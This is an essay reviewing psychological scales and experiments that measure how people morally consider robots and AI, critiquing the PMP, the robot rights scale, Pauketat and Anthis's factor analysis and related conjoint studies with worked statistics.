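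Each participant watched a video of one of three robots. One was human-shaped with a female face projected onto its head, one was a six-legged, spider-like machine, and one was a stationary block with a single eye. All three were called Ray and gave the same speech in the same recorded voice, so they differed only in how they looked. The participant then described how people might treat such a robot morally or immorally.

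The prompts followed moral foundations theory, according to which moral judgments draw on several separate kinds of intuition. Banks used six: care, fairness, loyalty, authority, purity and liberty. Each participant wrote about three randomly chosen foundations, and each story was randomly assigned to be about upholding or violating the value. The three robots, six foundations and two directions made 36 versions of the task.

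People readily imagined robots as beneficiaries and victims. They described humans affirming a robot's personhood, damaging its body, corrupting it with bad information and worshipping it as a god. Banks interpreted this to mean that a robot's perceived moral patiency may depend on whether people uphold or blur the line between humans and machines. She also noticed that the kind treatment people described was often partly utilitarian.

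The stories show what forms people imagine moral treatment of a robot could take. They can't show how many people think robots are moral patients, because every participant had to write as though moral treatment of a robot were possible. The invitation also said the survey was about "how robots might experience the world", which suggests that robots experience something.

With this groundwork done, Banks and Bowman published the PMP in 2023. The HRI Scale Database's *Perceived Moral Patiency Scale (PMP)* lists its 18 items, three for each foundation, all beginning with "This robot should". For example:

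- care: be engaged in conversation
- fairness: be treated as an equal
- loyalty: have a devoted protector
- authority: be obeyed
- purity: be protected from violent or lewd media
- liberty: be freed from control by others

The definition of a perceived moral patient changed. In 2021 it was an entity that the observer thinks can benefit or suffer at the hands of others, whereas the scale is meant to measure how far people think robots *warrant* moral consideration. Someone may hold the first belief without the second, thinking that a robot can be wronged in principle but that humans owe it nothing, perhaps because it would compete with them for resources.

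Oddly, none of the 18 items mentions cruelty, pain or damage. The other two care items are about considering the robot's opinions and helping it achieve its goals. Half of the foundation pairs in the 2021 study were violations, and harm to the robot's body was among the themes, but the final items describe only good treatment. A person who would be appalled to see someone torture a robot, but sees no reason to chat with it or consult it, would score low on care.

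Other items may measure respect for a useful machine, and the authority items seem especially likely to do so. A surgeon could agree that a surgical robot should "be admired for its skills" and that humans should "support its purpose" without thinking that anyone could wrong it. Banks herself made a similar point in 2021, when she observed that studies of obedience to robots were more about trust in their abilities than about moral concern.

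The items can also conflict. The purity item states that the robot "should only be allowed to consume wholesome information", while the liberty item states that it should be free of other people's control. A protective parent might restrict a child in the first way, but adults expect the freedom described in the second. Respondents who see robots as vulnerable might agree with the purity item and reject the liberty item, while those who see robots as oppressed might do the reverse. Both groups could get middling total scores even though they care about robots.

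### Does the robot's shape matter?

In 2025, *Perceptions of Moral Patiency Across Social Robot Morphologies* reanalyzed 1,395 of the stories, by 465 people, and recorded which of 36 forms of moral patiency each one contained. For the most part, the forms were about equally common in stories about the humanlike robot, the spider and the block.

There were two exceptions, both related to liberty. Participants who saw the spider-shaped robot were the most likely to write about giving up resources to it, and those who saw the humanlike robot were the most likely to write about designing robots to be free. The suggested explanation for the first is that people wanted to keep their distance from the spider-shaped robot. If that is right, people can let a robot have its own space or supplies out of discomfort as easily as concern, and they could agree with a questionnaire item about leaving robots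 alone for either reason.

The two exceptions may be due to chance. If the analysis did not correct for the number of comparisons, 36 comparisons at the usual 5% threshold would produce about two significant results on average (36 × .05 = 1.8), even if the robot's shape made no difference to any of them.

Other research suggests that shape does matter. *Whether We Care, How We Reason* (2026), a study of reactions to robot abuse, cites earlier findings that people feel more empathy for robots with humanlike features, protect them more and show more moral concern for them. These findings don't contradict the reanalysis, which recorded whether a kind of treatment appeared in a story, not how much the writer cared. Someone can describe smashing the spider and smashing the humanlike robot as the same sort of wrong and still find the second much worse. The reanalysis gives scale developers some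 reason to think that a single list of items may be relevant to robots of several shapes, though average scores may still differ between them.

### Moral agency as a contrast

Banks had earlier developed a scale that measures how far people see a machine as a moral agent, rather than as something owed moral consideration. According to the HRI Scale Database's *Perceived Moral Agency Scale (PMA)*, its ten items fall into two dimensions. Morality covers the machine's capacity for moral thought and intuition, and dependency covers its reliance on programming or human control. A machine that scores high on morality and low on dependency comes across as a moral agent in its own right.

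A high PMA score is a poor substitute for a high PMP score, and there is some reason to expect the two to diverge. Banks draws on moral typecasting theory, which says that the more people see one party in a moral event as the agent, the less they see it as the victim. People could therefore see a care robot that makes its own ethical decisions as having less claim to protection. Combining agency and patiency scores into one figure for "moral status" would hide this effect.

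In *The AI Double Standard* (2024), participants read about an assistant, either a human or a chatbot, and rated its positive and negative moral agency with newer items. For the chatbot, the PMA correlated .65 with positive moral agency and −.56 with negative. A measure of the capacity for right and wrong should correlate positively with both, since a being that can do evil is also a moral agent. The PMA therefore seems to measure in part whether people think the machine is good. This fits Banks's narrower definition of moral agency as the capacity to be good and do good.

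The correlations were weaker for chatbot assistants in general, at .52 and −.34. The negative correlation means the scales shared about 12% of their variance, compared with 31% for the individual chatbot. The agreement between two scales with the same name therefore depends on whether the target is one chatbot or the whole category.

### Rights, responsibilities and capabilities

Philosophers and lawyers disagree about robot rights. In *The Robot Rights and Responsibilities Scale*, Mays, Cummings and Katz (2024) say they think public opinion should carry weight while the principles are unsettled, but few researchers had asked the general population about robot rights. Their scale has 30 seven-point items, which the HRI Scale Database's *Robot's Rights and Responsibilities Scale* sorts into three groups.

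Nineteen items are about rights, such as voting, citizenship, payment for work, free time, trade unions, marriage to other robots and deciding when to be turned off. Five are about responsibilities, such as acting peacefully and respecting human life. The remaining six are about whether it is OK to create robots with certain capabilities, such as jumping higher or thinking faster than people.

Separating the three makes sense, because only the first concerns what people owe to robots. A person who fears robots may well agree strongly that robots have a responsibility to respect human life, and an engineer who sees robots purely as tools will be happy for them to lift heavy weights. If a researcher averaged all 30 items, someone who rejected every right (1 on each) but agreed fully with everything else (7 on each) would score (19 × 1 + 11 × 7) / 30 = 3.2, not far below the midpoint of 4. Researchers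 interested in moral consideration should therefore use the rights score alone. The mix of items probably also explains why the raters complained that the items don't match the definition, which mentions only entitlement to rights.

Even the rights score measures a particular kind of moral consideration. Many of the 19 rights are those of an adult citizen, who can understand a ballot and consent to a contract. In Gray and colleagues' terms, these rights seem to depend more on agency than on experience. Most people would deny a toddler the right to vote, serve on a jury, marry or adopt, even though toddlers are clearly moral patients. None of the 19 is simply a right not to be treated cruelly. The closest is a right to sue anyone who commits a crime against the robot, which presupposes that such crimes exist.

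The scale leaves out protection from cruelty, the one right that most people supported in the survey by Lima and colleagues, so many respondents probably score near the bottom. At that end of the scale, someone who would intervene to stop a robot being tormented can get the same score as someone who would join in. The scale should be better at distinguishing among people who already take robot citizenship seriously, and that may be enough for the political question that Mays and colleagues asked.

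### What a person can reject and still oppose cruelty

Items about harm come closest to measuring a minimum of moral consideration. *Anti Robot Speciesism* (2025) used four items about a robot that could do everything humans can. Respondents rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed that it would be morally wrong to override the robot's autonomy, harm it intentionally, let it die or exploit it for personal gain. Alpha was .89, which implies an average correlation between items of about .67.

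The correlations are so high that most respondents evidently gave similar answers to all four items. But someone can oppose smashing a robot and see nothing wrong with making money from its labour. The two items about autonomy and death also assume that a robot has a will of its own and can die. A respondent who doesn't believe this may disagree with them for that reason alone, and the researcher would record a lack of moral concern. The same study separately measured whether people thought the robot could understand that it was being harmed, so researchers can at least see how far answers about wrongness follow beliefs about the robot's mind.

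A questionnaire in *Attitudinal Change in Elderly Citizens Toward Social Robots* had one subscale for "moral relatedness", with items such as whether it matters how people treat robots, and another for "psychological relatedness". The item about feeling sorry for the robot if others were cruel to it was in the psychological subscale. Separating pity from moral judgment seems right, since people feel sorry for characters in films without thinking that anyone has wronged the actor.

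A person may also condemn cruelty to a robot because of what it reveals about the cruel person. *Ethical Asymmetry in Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) bases its vignettes, short written scenarios about the treatment of robots, on the virtues of prudence, justice, courage and temperance. Only the definition of justice refers to the robot's ethical standing. The definition of temperance includes restraint and a warning against excessive attachment to robots. A respondent who disapproves of kicking a robot because it shows a lack of self-control would agree with an item saying that kicking a robot is wrong, but could consistently reject nearly every item on the PMP.

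The table compares the main kinds of content. The third column gives a reason why someone who opposes cruelty to a machine for the machine's own sake could still reject the item.

| What the item asks for | Example | Reason to reject it while opposing cruelty | Meaning for a chatbot without a body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protection from harm | wrong to harm the entity (Ladak and colleagues) | hardly any | unclear what counts as harm |
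| Survival | wrong to let the robot die (*Anti Robot Speciesism*) | a machine can't die | could mean deletion, or the end of a conversation |
| Respect | deserves to be treated with respect (*The AI Double Standard*) | respect is for those who earn it | clear enough, mainly politeness |
| Equality | treated as humans are treated (PMP) | animals aren't our equals either | clear, though few human needs apply |
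| Freedom | freed from control by others (PMP) | a free machine might be dangerous | clear |
| Legal rights | allowed to vote (Robot Rights and Responsibilities) | toddlers can't vote either | unclear whether each copy gets a vote |

Low scores on the liberty items need especially careful interpretation. A person could be convinced that an AI system suffers and still insist on strict human control because they think it might hurt people, just as societies confine dangerous people without concluding that it is acceptable to torture them. That person's low score would reflect fear, and perhaps considerable respect for the system's abilities.

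### Using robot items for chatbots

Most of these items were written for physical robots, and researchers who study chatbots have adapted existing items. *The AI Double Standard* adapted six from an earlier scale of how people think AI should be treated. The scale's sample item is about whether "Robots/AIs" deserve respect. The six items had an alpha of .88 for a chatbot and .89 for a human assistant. The Sentience Institute also averages items like these into indices in its Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey.

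The similar alphas show that the answers were about equally consistent for both targets, but they are not evidence that the items meant the same thing for each. People might interpret "respect" as saying please when the target is a chatbot and as fair pay and decent hours when it is a human, and the items could correlate just as well in either case. Comparing the two averages would require measurement invariance.

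Several PMP items would change meaning if they asked about chatbots instead of robots. Engaging a robot in conversation is a kindness, or at least a courtesy, but conversation is how people use chatbots, so anyone who finds them handy might agree with that item. Protecting a chatbot from lewd or violent material sounds like filtering its training data, which a parent could support purely for the sake of the children who will use it. These items would probably raise the scores of people who have no moral concern for chatbots.

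Only some items in the Robot Rights and Responsibilities Scale would transfer well to software. Five of the six capability items are about lifting, seeing or moving and make no sense for software. Five of the rights are about the machine's programming, its inner states or its off switch, and these apply to a chatbot at least as well as to a robot. A right to consent to software updates may even be easier to picture for a system that is only software. As with the PMP's liberty items, a respondent could refuse these rights out of concern for safety.

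*Robots and AI are not one moral category* argues that if conscious experience is what makes something a moral patient, a conscious system without a body would be one in the same broad sense as a conscious robot. But a body can still affect how people answer, because robots have what the article calls "moral appearance". People infer a mind from visible cues, and those inferences shape their moral judgments. If an item refers to "robots/AIs", one respondent may picture a face with eyes and another a box of text. Some of the variation in the answers will then come from what people pictured, even if they would all agree about any particular machine.

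The choice of items can affect a score more than the choice of machine. A respondent might think about a humanoid robot roughly as many people think about a working horse. In this view, the robot can suffer and deserves moral concern, and it is very wrong to hurt it or let it die needlessly, but it should do as it is told and earn money for its owner. This person could score 100 out of 100 on the two patiency items used by Ladak and colleagues. On the four items from *Anti Robot Speciesism*, they would score 50 if they agreed fully about harm and death and not at all about autonomy and exploitation. On the PMP, they might accept a devoted protector but reject equality, obedience and freedom, and so score somewhere in the lower half. On the rights items of the Robot Rights and Responsibilities Scale, they could get the lowest possible score.

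## Whether the measures share one construct

Someone who regards a humanoid robot as a kind of working horse scores high on some scales and low on others. To find out how often respondents answer this way, researchers need to give the same people many measures. Pauketat and Anthis (2022) did so in *Predicting the Moral Consideration of Artificial Intelligences*. They recruited 300 Americans through Prolific, a website that pays study participants, and analysed the 283 who passed an attention check.

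The respondents judged "robots/AI" or "artificial beings" as a group. The survey's definition covered robots, virtual copies of human brains and problem-solving programs, with or without a body, existing now or in the future. Some questions covered current and future AI separately, and "current" meant 2021, before ChatGPT existed.

### Nine measures and one sample

| Measure | Sample item or task | Answers | Items | Alpha |
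|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mind perception, current AI | how capable it is of "having feelings" or "thinking analytically" | 0–100 | 6 | .82 |
| Mind perception, future AI | the same | 0–100 | 6 | .86 |
| Sentience value, current AI | whether its feelings are worth the same as human feelings | 1–7 | 1 | – |
| Sentience value, future AI | the same | 1–7 | 1 | – |
| Adapted MES | place "robots" or "charity worker" in a circle of moral concern | 0–3 | 12 | .80 |
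| Moral exclusion | "I believe that considerations of fairness apply to artificial beings too" (reversed) | 1–7 | 3 | .91 |
| Rights activism | "I would join an online campaign against the discrimination of robots/AI" | 1–7 | 3 | .93 |
| Policy support | "No cruel punishment or treatment should be inflicted on completely autonomous robots/AI" | 1–5 | 6 | .89 |
| Donation | give any part of a $2 bonus to one of five organisations | $0–2 | 1 | – |

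All three moral exclusion items are worded in favour of including AI, so agreeing with them lowers the exclusion score. A negative correlation between exclusion and activism therefore means that people who agree with the pro-AI statements in the exclusion scale also tend to agree with those in the activism scale.

Researchers disagree about which of these measures count as moral consideration. Pauketat and Anthis treat all nine as forms of it. *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (2025) equates moral consideration with inclusion in the moral circle and describes mind perception as closely tied to it. *Which Artificial Intelligences Do People Care About Most?* (2024) treats the wrongness of harm as a core aspect of moral consideration and rights as a further one. The sentience value question is hard to classify because it mixes a belief about minds with a judgment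 about value. A respondent who thinks that today's AI has no feelings can hardly answer that those feelings are worth as much as a human's.

### Strong and weak correlations

The table shows how each measure correlated with four of the others.

| | Moral exclusion | Policy support | Adapted MES | Donation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mind perception, current AI | −.41 | .43 | .08 | −.03 |
| Mind perception, future AI | −.58 | .60 | .16 | .09 |
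| Sentience value, current AI | −.59 | .55 | .24 | .06 |
| Sentience value, future AI | −.77 | .72 | .25 | .12 |
| Rights activism | −.80 | .77 | .24 | .10 |
| Policy support | −.81 | – | .30 | .13 |
| Moral exclusion | – | −.81 | −.26 | −.15 |
| Adapted MES | −.26 | .30 | – | .17 |

Moral exclusion, rights activism and policy support are so closely related that they may well be one construct. Correcting for random error, using alpha as the estimate of reliability, strengthens the correlation of exclusion with policy support from −.81 to −.90, and with activism from −.80 to −.87.

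The correlations between single items tell the same story. If two scales have $k_1$ and $k_2$ items, the items within each correlate $r_1$ and $r_2$ on average, and the total scores correlate $R$, then the average correlation between an item from one scale and an item from the other is

$$r_{12} = R\,\sqrt{\frac{[1+(k_1-1)r_1]\,[1+(k_2-1)r_2]}{k_1 k_2}}$$

provided that the items have similar spreads. The alpha of .89 for policy support implies that its items correlate about .57 with one another. By the formula, they correlate about .60 with the exclusion items (ignoring the sign) and .58 with the activism items. So a respondent's answer about one AI policy predicts their answer about fairness as well as it predicts their answer about another policy, and it is hard to see what the policy scale measures that the fairness statements don't. The activism items are slightly more distinctive. They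 correlate about .82 with one another and .69 with the exclusion items, perhaps because joining a campaign takes more commitment than holding an opinion, or perhaps because the items resemble one another in wording.

Perceived mind correlates less strongly with these scales, and beliefs about future AI correlate more strongly than beliefs about current AI. This may be because the sample policy item concerns "completely autonomous" AI, which is closer to the AI people expect than to anything they had used in 2021. Ratings of current sentience also averaged only 1.92 on a scale that starts at 1, and when so many people give nearly the lowest answer, there is little variation to correlate with other measures.

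The adapted MES has the weakest correlations of any questionnaire measure, from .08 to .30 in absolute value, even though two of its twelve entries are "robots" and "AI". Those two can contribute at most 6 of the 36 possible points. The other ten entries are a family member, a neighbour, a person of a different religion, a charity worker, a refugee, a murderer, a chimpanzee, a chicken, an apple tree and a coral reef.

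The average total was 17.29, and two respondents could both score 17 with very different views of machines. The first puts the family member and the neighbour in the inner circle (3 points each), the other-religion person, the charity worker, the refugee and the chimpanzee in the outer circle (2 each), and the chicken, the tree and the reef on the fringes (1 each). The murderer, robots and AI get 0. The second gives 3 points to the family member, 2 each to the neighbour, the charity worker, robots and AI, 0 to the murderer, and 1 to each of the other entries. That is 13 points for living things and 4 of the 6 available for machines. A researcher who saw only the totals would conclude that the two were equally likely to care about AI.

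The two AI entries may account for much of the small correlation (.30) between the total score and AI policy support. Suppose that concern for the ten other entities were unrelated to policy support, while the points for robots and AI correlated .60 with it and had a standard deviation of 1.5. Since the total has a standard deviation of 4.78, it would still correlate .60 × 1.5 / 4.78, or about .19, with policy support.

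### What the factor analysis found

Pauketat and Anthis ran an exploratory factor analysis on all 38 questionnaire items, leaving out the donation, and tried one to six factors. One factor fit badly (TLI = .50, RMSEA = .139). Three fit better (TLI = .68, RMSEA = .111), and six fit better still (TLI = .88, RMSEA = .069). By the usual benchmarks, the six-factor TLI is still poor and the RMSEA is between good and mediocre, so even six factors do not describe the answers well.

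The six factors were:

- Practical Consideration: the exclusion, activism and policy items, and the value of future AI's feelings
- Comfortable Expansion: seven MES entries, from the neighbour to the chicken
- Current Emotion: the emotional capacities of current AI, and the value of its feelings
- Future Emotion: the emotional capacities of future AI
- Cognition Perception: thinking, rationality and self-control in both current and future AI
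- Novel Expansion: the MES entries for apple trees, robots and AI

Pauketat and Anthis then grouped the six factors into three conceptual dimensions: mind perception (the two emotion factors and the cognition factor), psychological expansion (the two MES factors) and practical consideration. The grouping is sensible, but it is an interpretation, and the three-factor model fitted badly.

The poor fit of the one-factor model is also weaker evidence against a single construct than it seems. Ten of the 38 items concern people, animals, a tree and a reef, and nobody would expect one attitude to explain both concern for refugees and belief in robot rationality. Another 12 items are about what AI can think or feel. Only 16 directly concern what AI deserves or what its feelings are worth, and 13 of those load mainly on Practical Consideration, with absolute loadings of at least .52. The other three,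 current sentience value and the two MES entries for machines, load between .34 and .39 on the same factor. The measures of what AI deserves are therefore mostly related, and much of the apparent variety in moral consideration of AI comes from including beliefs about minds and concern for other beings.

The MES entries for machines have a loading pattern unlike that of the other entries, as this selection shows.

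| MES entry | Practical Consideration | Comfortable Expansion | Novel Expansion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refugee | .02 | .68 | .00 |
| Chimpanzee | .09 | .57 | .26 |
| Apple tree | −.06 | .28 | .46 |
| Coral reef | .04 | .27 | .29 |
| Robot | .37 | .13 | .35 |
| AI | .39 | .16 | .37 |

People's placement of robots is more closely related to their views on AI fairness and rights than to the tendency that leads them to care about refugees and chimpanzees. This is a good reason to report the two AI entries separately instead of combining them into a total. The name "Novel Expansion" may be too strong an interpretation of a weak factor, though. The factor includes apple trees, which aren't novel, and if most people place trees and machines near the bottom, the similar skew in the ratings could be enough to make them correlate.

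The mind perception items help show how respondents differ, which Gray and colleagues left open because their agency and experience dimensions described differences between characters. Some respondents credited AI with more thought than others did, and some credited it with more feeling, but the two did not reliably go together. However, the HRI Scale Database's *Unidimensional Mind Perception* (2025) records a 2022 article by Tzelios and colleagues that reports evidence for a single dimension, using capacities from remembering and self-control to hunger and pain. The number of dimensions may depend on the targets. Thinking and feeling tend to rise together among humans, animals and objects, but AI is unusual because people credit it with thinking and largely deny that it feels.

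All of this evidence comes from one sample of 283 people. Pauketat and Anthis tested 38 items, so they had about seven respondents per item, fewer than the ten that Saad and colleagues look for in scale development. The sample was also fairly liberal, and Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2026), in *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes*, found substantial differences between Prolific users and a nationally representative sample. Differences in average scores don't necessarily mean that the factors differ, but the same six factors may not appear in the general population.

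### Real dimensions, shared wording or one general attitude

Factors can reflect how questions were asked as well as real differences in attitude. In this survey, most concepts had their own response format. Respondents sorted entities into circles for the MES, moved a slider from 0 to 100 for mind perception, and rated their agreement with statements for exclusion, activism and policy. A tendency to choose high numbers or agree with statements would create correlations within each format, whatever respondents thought of AI.

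This has a precedent in another moral questionnaire, the 30-item Moral Foundations Questionnaire. It is supposed to measure five moral domains, such as harm and loyalty, but it uses two kinds of items. For some, people rate how relevant a consideration is to a moral judgment, and for others they make the judgment itself. *Measuring Morality* (Wormley, Scott et al., 2023) analysed data from 464,229 people and found that a model fit much better when it accounted for the two kinds of items.

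The activism scale shows signs of a similar problem. It originally had six items, three of which were about opposing robots, for example by signing a petition to protect people from harmful ones. Pauketat and Anthis reversed the scores on those three, expecting people who would campaign for robots to be unwilling to campaign against them. But the reversed items correlated negatively with the rest, meaning that people who said they would campaign for robots were also more likely to say they would campaign against them. Pauketat and Anthis suggest that the mixture of items confused people. A habit of agreeing or a general willingness to sign petitions would produce the same result. Removing the three items raised alpha to .93, but a general readiness to protest still counts as concern for AI on the remaining scale.

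Still, wording and format can't explain the whole pattern. The questions about thinking and about feeling used the same slider, yet their answers formed separate factors. The two sentience value questions differed only in whether the AI was current or future, yet one loaded mainly on Current Emotion and the other on Practical Consideration. The MES entries for machines loaded partly with the policy statements, although the response formats were completely different. Ladak and colleagues also measured perceived experience and moral patiency on the same 0-to-100 scale and found that the two were distinct.

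A third possibility is that the measures reflect both a general attitude and narrower ones. People may differ in how seriously they take the moral claims of AI overall, and also in specific beliefs, such as whether machines will ever feel pain. This would explain why the seven questionnaire measures that concern only AI all correlate in the expected direction, with an average absolute correlation of .58. The adapted MES correlates only .22 with them on average.

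Pauketat and Anthis also clustered respondents by their moral consideration scores and their emotions towards AI. The three groups formed a gradient, with 63 people high in moral consideration, 110 in the middle and 110 low. This fits a general attitude, but clustering people on correlated measures usually produces such a gradient. The number of groups was also uncertain, since one statistic supported two and another supported eight.

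A bifactor model is the usual way to represent a general attitude with specific ones beneath it. Every item loads on a general factor and on one specific factor, which it shares with a few other items. The factors are normally uncorrelated, so the correlation between two items is the sum of what each shared factor contributes. If every item loads .60 on the general factor and .50 on its specific factor, two items with the same specific factor correlate at .60² + .50² = .61, and two with different specific factors correlate at .60² = .36.

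A model with a general factor is hard to distinguish from one with several correlated factors and no general factor. Suppose that, in the second model, each item loads .78 on its own factor and the factors correlate .59. Two items on the same factor then correlate .78² = .61, and two on different factors correlate .61 × .59 = .36. The general-factor model can produce the same correlations, in which case fit indices can't distinguish the two. Researchers can tell them apart only when the loadings vary in ways that one model can reproduce and the other can't.

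Weak specific factors are not conclusive either. Petras argues in a dissertation that we should expect them, given the features of bifactor models and the way psychologists usually design their measures. A researcher who found a strong general factor and a weak specific factor for rights could not immediately conclude that views on rights are not a separate construct.

Pauketat and Anthis's data should be followed up with a confirmatory comparison of four models in a new sample: one with several correlated factors, one with a single factor, one with a general factor and specific ones (a bifactor model), and one that adds factors for the response formats. It would be best to leave out the MES entries for humans and nature, which make a single factor look worse than it should. *Understanding the Rising Human-AI Affective Bonding* (2026) compared the first three models for a questionnaire about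 emotional bonds with AI, with four factors in the correlated model. No one seems to have done the same for a comparable set of moral consideration measures since 2022.

Better statistics won't fully solve the problem while each concept is measured in its own format. A stronger design, which psychologists call multitrait-multimethod, would ask about feelings, fairness and rights in at least two formats each. If answers about fairness on a 0-to-100 slider correlate more with agreement with fairness statements than with slider answers about rights, then fairness is a real dimension. If the slider answers instead correlate mostly with one another, the format produces much of the correlation. This design would roughly double the number of questions, which may be why researchers have been slow to adopt it.

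### Predictors that restate the outcome

Two measures of the same construct should have similar predictors. Pauketat and Anthis tested many, including being a science fiction fan and techno-animism, the belief that technology can have a spirit or a life of its own. The table gives standardised coefficients, which show how many standard deviations the outcome changes when the predictor rises by one standard deviation. Pauketat and Anthis added the predictors in steps, and each coefficient comes from the step in which they added that predictor. "Moral inclusion" is their moral exclusion measure with the sign reversed.

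| Predictor | Moral inclusion | Mind perception, future AI | Adapted MES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science fiction fan identity | .36 | .30 | .07 |
| Techno-animism | .38 | .28 | .02 |
| Substratism | −.48 | −.30 | −.18 |
| Positive emotions towards AI | .29 | .19 | .08 |
| Global citizenship | .16 | .16 | .23 |
| Abstract thinking | .00 | −.01 | .19 |
| Variance explained by the full model | 70% | 44% | 17% |

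The adapted MES again differs from the other measures. Global citizenship and a tendency to think abstractly predicted scores on it, while science fiction and techno-animism hardly did. It seems to measure a broad moral outlook of which machines are a small part.

Substratism was the strongest predictor of moral inclusion in the table, partly because the questions overlap. The substratism scale includes the item "Morally, artificial beings always count for less than humans". Anyone who agrees with it has already said that they give AI less moral weight, so it is unsurprising that they are less inclined to apply fairness to AI. It is even less surprising that they deny its feelings are worth the same as a human's, because that is almost the same question.

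The overlap is only partial, since most dog owners presumably think that dogs count for less than humans and still care about them a great deal. But the item also doesn't measure substratism in the strict sense, which is discounting AI because of what it is made of. The item doesn't specify why artificial beings count for less, so someone may agree with it because they believe that AI can't suffer.

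Researchers have used the same scale both as a predictor and as an outcome. In *Extending Perspective Taking to Non-Human Animals and Artificial Entities*, Ladak, Wilks and Anthis (2023) adapted it from a scale of speciesism, which measures how far people give animals less moral worth than humans. They used both scales as outcomes, to measure the moral attitudes they hoped to change. Using a scale as evidence about the causes of an attitude in one study and as a measure of that attitude in another needs an explanation.

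In their first experiment, 271 people read about the life of a farmed pig. The respondents' stated moral concern for farmed pigs correlated −.62 with speciesism, which gives an idea of how large the overlap can be. It correlated .54 with empathic concern for the pig in the article and .49 with feeling close to that pig. The last two correlations are more informative about what might lead people to care, because those measures are about feelings towards one animal and don't restate a general moral ranking.

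Pauketat and Anthis's other predictors have similar problems. The anthropomorphism scale included a question about the extent to which the average robot has consciousness, and its scores predicted only how much mind people saw in current AI and how much they valued its feelings. A scale of human-centred social norms included a question about whether people important to the respondent think that robots can't have feelings. The threat scales originally included statements that robots should be entitled to share humanity's resources and should be able to evolve independently of humanity. These statements are close to items about rights, and Pauketat and Anthis removed both because they lowered reliability.

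Researchers can reduce the problem by deleting predictor items that mention moral weight and checking whether the effect remains. Experiments avoid it altogether. In the first study of *Anti Robot Speciesism*, some of the 204 participants saw a picture of a human and were told it was a human. Others saw a picture from the same set but were told it was an advanced humanoid robot. People anticipated less comfort in interacting with the supposed robot, so the label must have made the difference. Comfort isn't moral consideration, but researchers could use the same method to ask about fairness or harm.

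### What the donations measured

The donation was the only measure that cost respondents anything, and it correlated at most .17 with the others. The correlations are probably low mostly because of where the money went, though they could also mean that questionnaires about AI have little to do with how people act.

Respondents could keep their $2 bonus or give some of it to an organisation that works to reduce the suffering of nonhumans. The choices were Mercy For Animals, the World Wildlife Fund, the Center on Long-Term Risk, the Future of Life Institute and the Center for Reducing Suffering. The first two received the most donations. The strongest predictor of giving was a diet that restricts animal products, which makes sense if respondents were thinking about animals. A person who cares deeply about AI could have kept the money because none of the familiar organisations was connected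 to AI.

The link with the adapted MES, the largest of the eight, may also have a simple explanation. The scale includes a chimpanzee, a chicken and a coral reef, so it partly measures concern for what the two popular charities protect. Pauketat and Anthis suggest that the small correlations between donations and some of the AI measures may show moral consideration spreading from animals to AI, or the other way round. These correlations could equally reflect a general generosity that leads people both to give money and to agree with kind statements.

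Random error also lowers the correlation. The average gift was $0.29 with a standard deviation of $0.53, which suggests that many people gave nothing, and the same person may well make a different decision about such a small sum on another day. If the MES had a reliability of .80 and the donation .60, the corrected correlation would be .17 / √(.80 × .60), or about .25. Pauketat and Anthis report an alpha of .80 for the MES, but the .60 is an assumption, because nobody asked the same people to donate twice.

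Even a correlation of .25 would mean that MES scores explain only about 6% of the variance in giving. With 283 people, the 95% confidence interval for the original .17 runs from about .05 to .28, or about .08 to .41 after the same correction, so the questionnaire could predict giving moderately well or hardly at all. The giving also went largely to animals, which makes it poor evidence about whether people would make a sacrifice for AI. A better measure would be an outcome in which the AI itself appears to gain or lose, as in the AI Harm Game introduced in *Moral Concern for AI*.

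## Experiments that change which AI is judged

Someone who told Pauketat and Anthis that fairness doesn't apply to "artificial beings" might still object to a stranger smashing a robot puppy, and someone who supported AI rights might never have thought of extending them to a chatbot. To learn how far a general answer holds for a particular system, researchers have to ask the same question about different AIs.

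### Which features people respond to

Ladak, Harris and Anthis did this with imaginary machines in *Which Artificial Intelligences Do People Care About Most?* They used a conjoint experiment, a method common in marketing that estimates how much each feature of a product affects people's choices. They showed 1,163 Americans two artificial beings side by side in a table and asked which would be more morally wrong to harm. The table listed seven features, drawn at random for each participant from a set of 11. The level of each feature was also random, so one being might express emotions "to a great extent" but have no body, while the other had a human-like body and expressed no emotions. Each participant made 13 choices between two descriptions, which gave 30,238 judged descriptions in total.

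Because the levels were random, beings with a given feature were otherwise the same, on average, as those without it. The researchers could therefore compare how often participants picked beings from each group. The table gives the differences in percentage points, each with a standard error of about one point.

| Feature | Baseline | Middle level | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acts on moral judgments | not at all | 11.3 | 23.7 |
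| Expresses emotions | not at all | 10.1 | 22.1 |
| Recognises emotions | not at all | 10.9 | 18.4 |
| Cooperates with humans | not at all | 9.9 | 17.6 |
| Body | none | 6.6 (robot-like) | 15.9 (human-like) |
| Tries to avoid damage | not at all | 6.7 | 12.2 |
| Uses human language | not at all | 7.0 | 11.3 |
| Autonomy | not at all | 6.2 | 10.6 |
| Complexity of its program | not at all | 5.5 | 9.1 |
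| Intelligence | somewhat | – | 8.4 |

The eleventh feature was the being's purpose. Participants picked social companions more often than subjects of scientific experiments (by 8.2 points), business workers (9.9) or entertainers (11.5).

Participants had to pick one being from each pair, so the overall rate of being picked was 50%. The effects of moral judgment therefore correspond to rates of about 38% for beings that never act on moral judgments, 50% for those that do so somewhat and 62% for those that do so to a great extent. That is a large effect for one of the seven features in the table, but no single feature determined which being participants picked.

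Four of the five strongest features concern how an AI deals with people. The researchers suggest that this is because people see AI as a threat and grant it moral consideration only if its intentions seem good. This would depart from the usual theory that people care about a being because it can feel. But participants could have inferred feelings from the AI's behaviour. The experiment described only behaviour, such as expressing emotions rather than having them, to avoid telling sceptics that machines have feelings. Participants may also have been thinking of human interests. Harming a cooperative machine deprives people of its help, and harming one that tries to do right can seem ungrateful, whether or not it feels anything.

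People's stated priorities only partly predicted their choices. In a pretest, other participants rated the importance of 24 features. They ranked cooperation first, moral judgment second and language fourth, but language had one of the weaker effects on choices.

### What the choice between two AIs leaves out

The single outcome, which being is more wrong to harm, doesn't measure how wrong people think the harm is. A participant who would rate the wrongness of harming two beings at 90 and 45 out of 100 picks the same being as one who would rate it at 2 and 1. A participant who thinks it could never be wrong to harm a machine also has to pick one, perhaps by imagining which would look worse. The effects in the table could therefore be just as large in a population that cared very little about any AI. Participants said separately whether harming an artificial being could ever be wrong, but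 the effects in the table don't measure that.

Harm is also only one part of moral consideration. Autonomy made harming an AI seem more wrong, but it might have had a smaller or even negative effect on support for an AI's right to freedom, because an autonomous machine can also seem dangerous.

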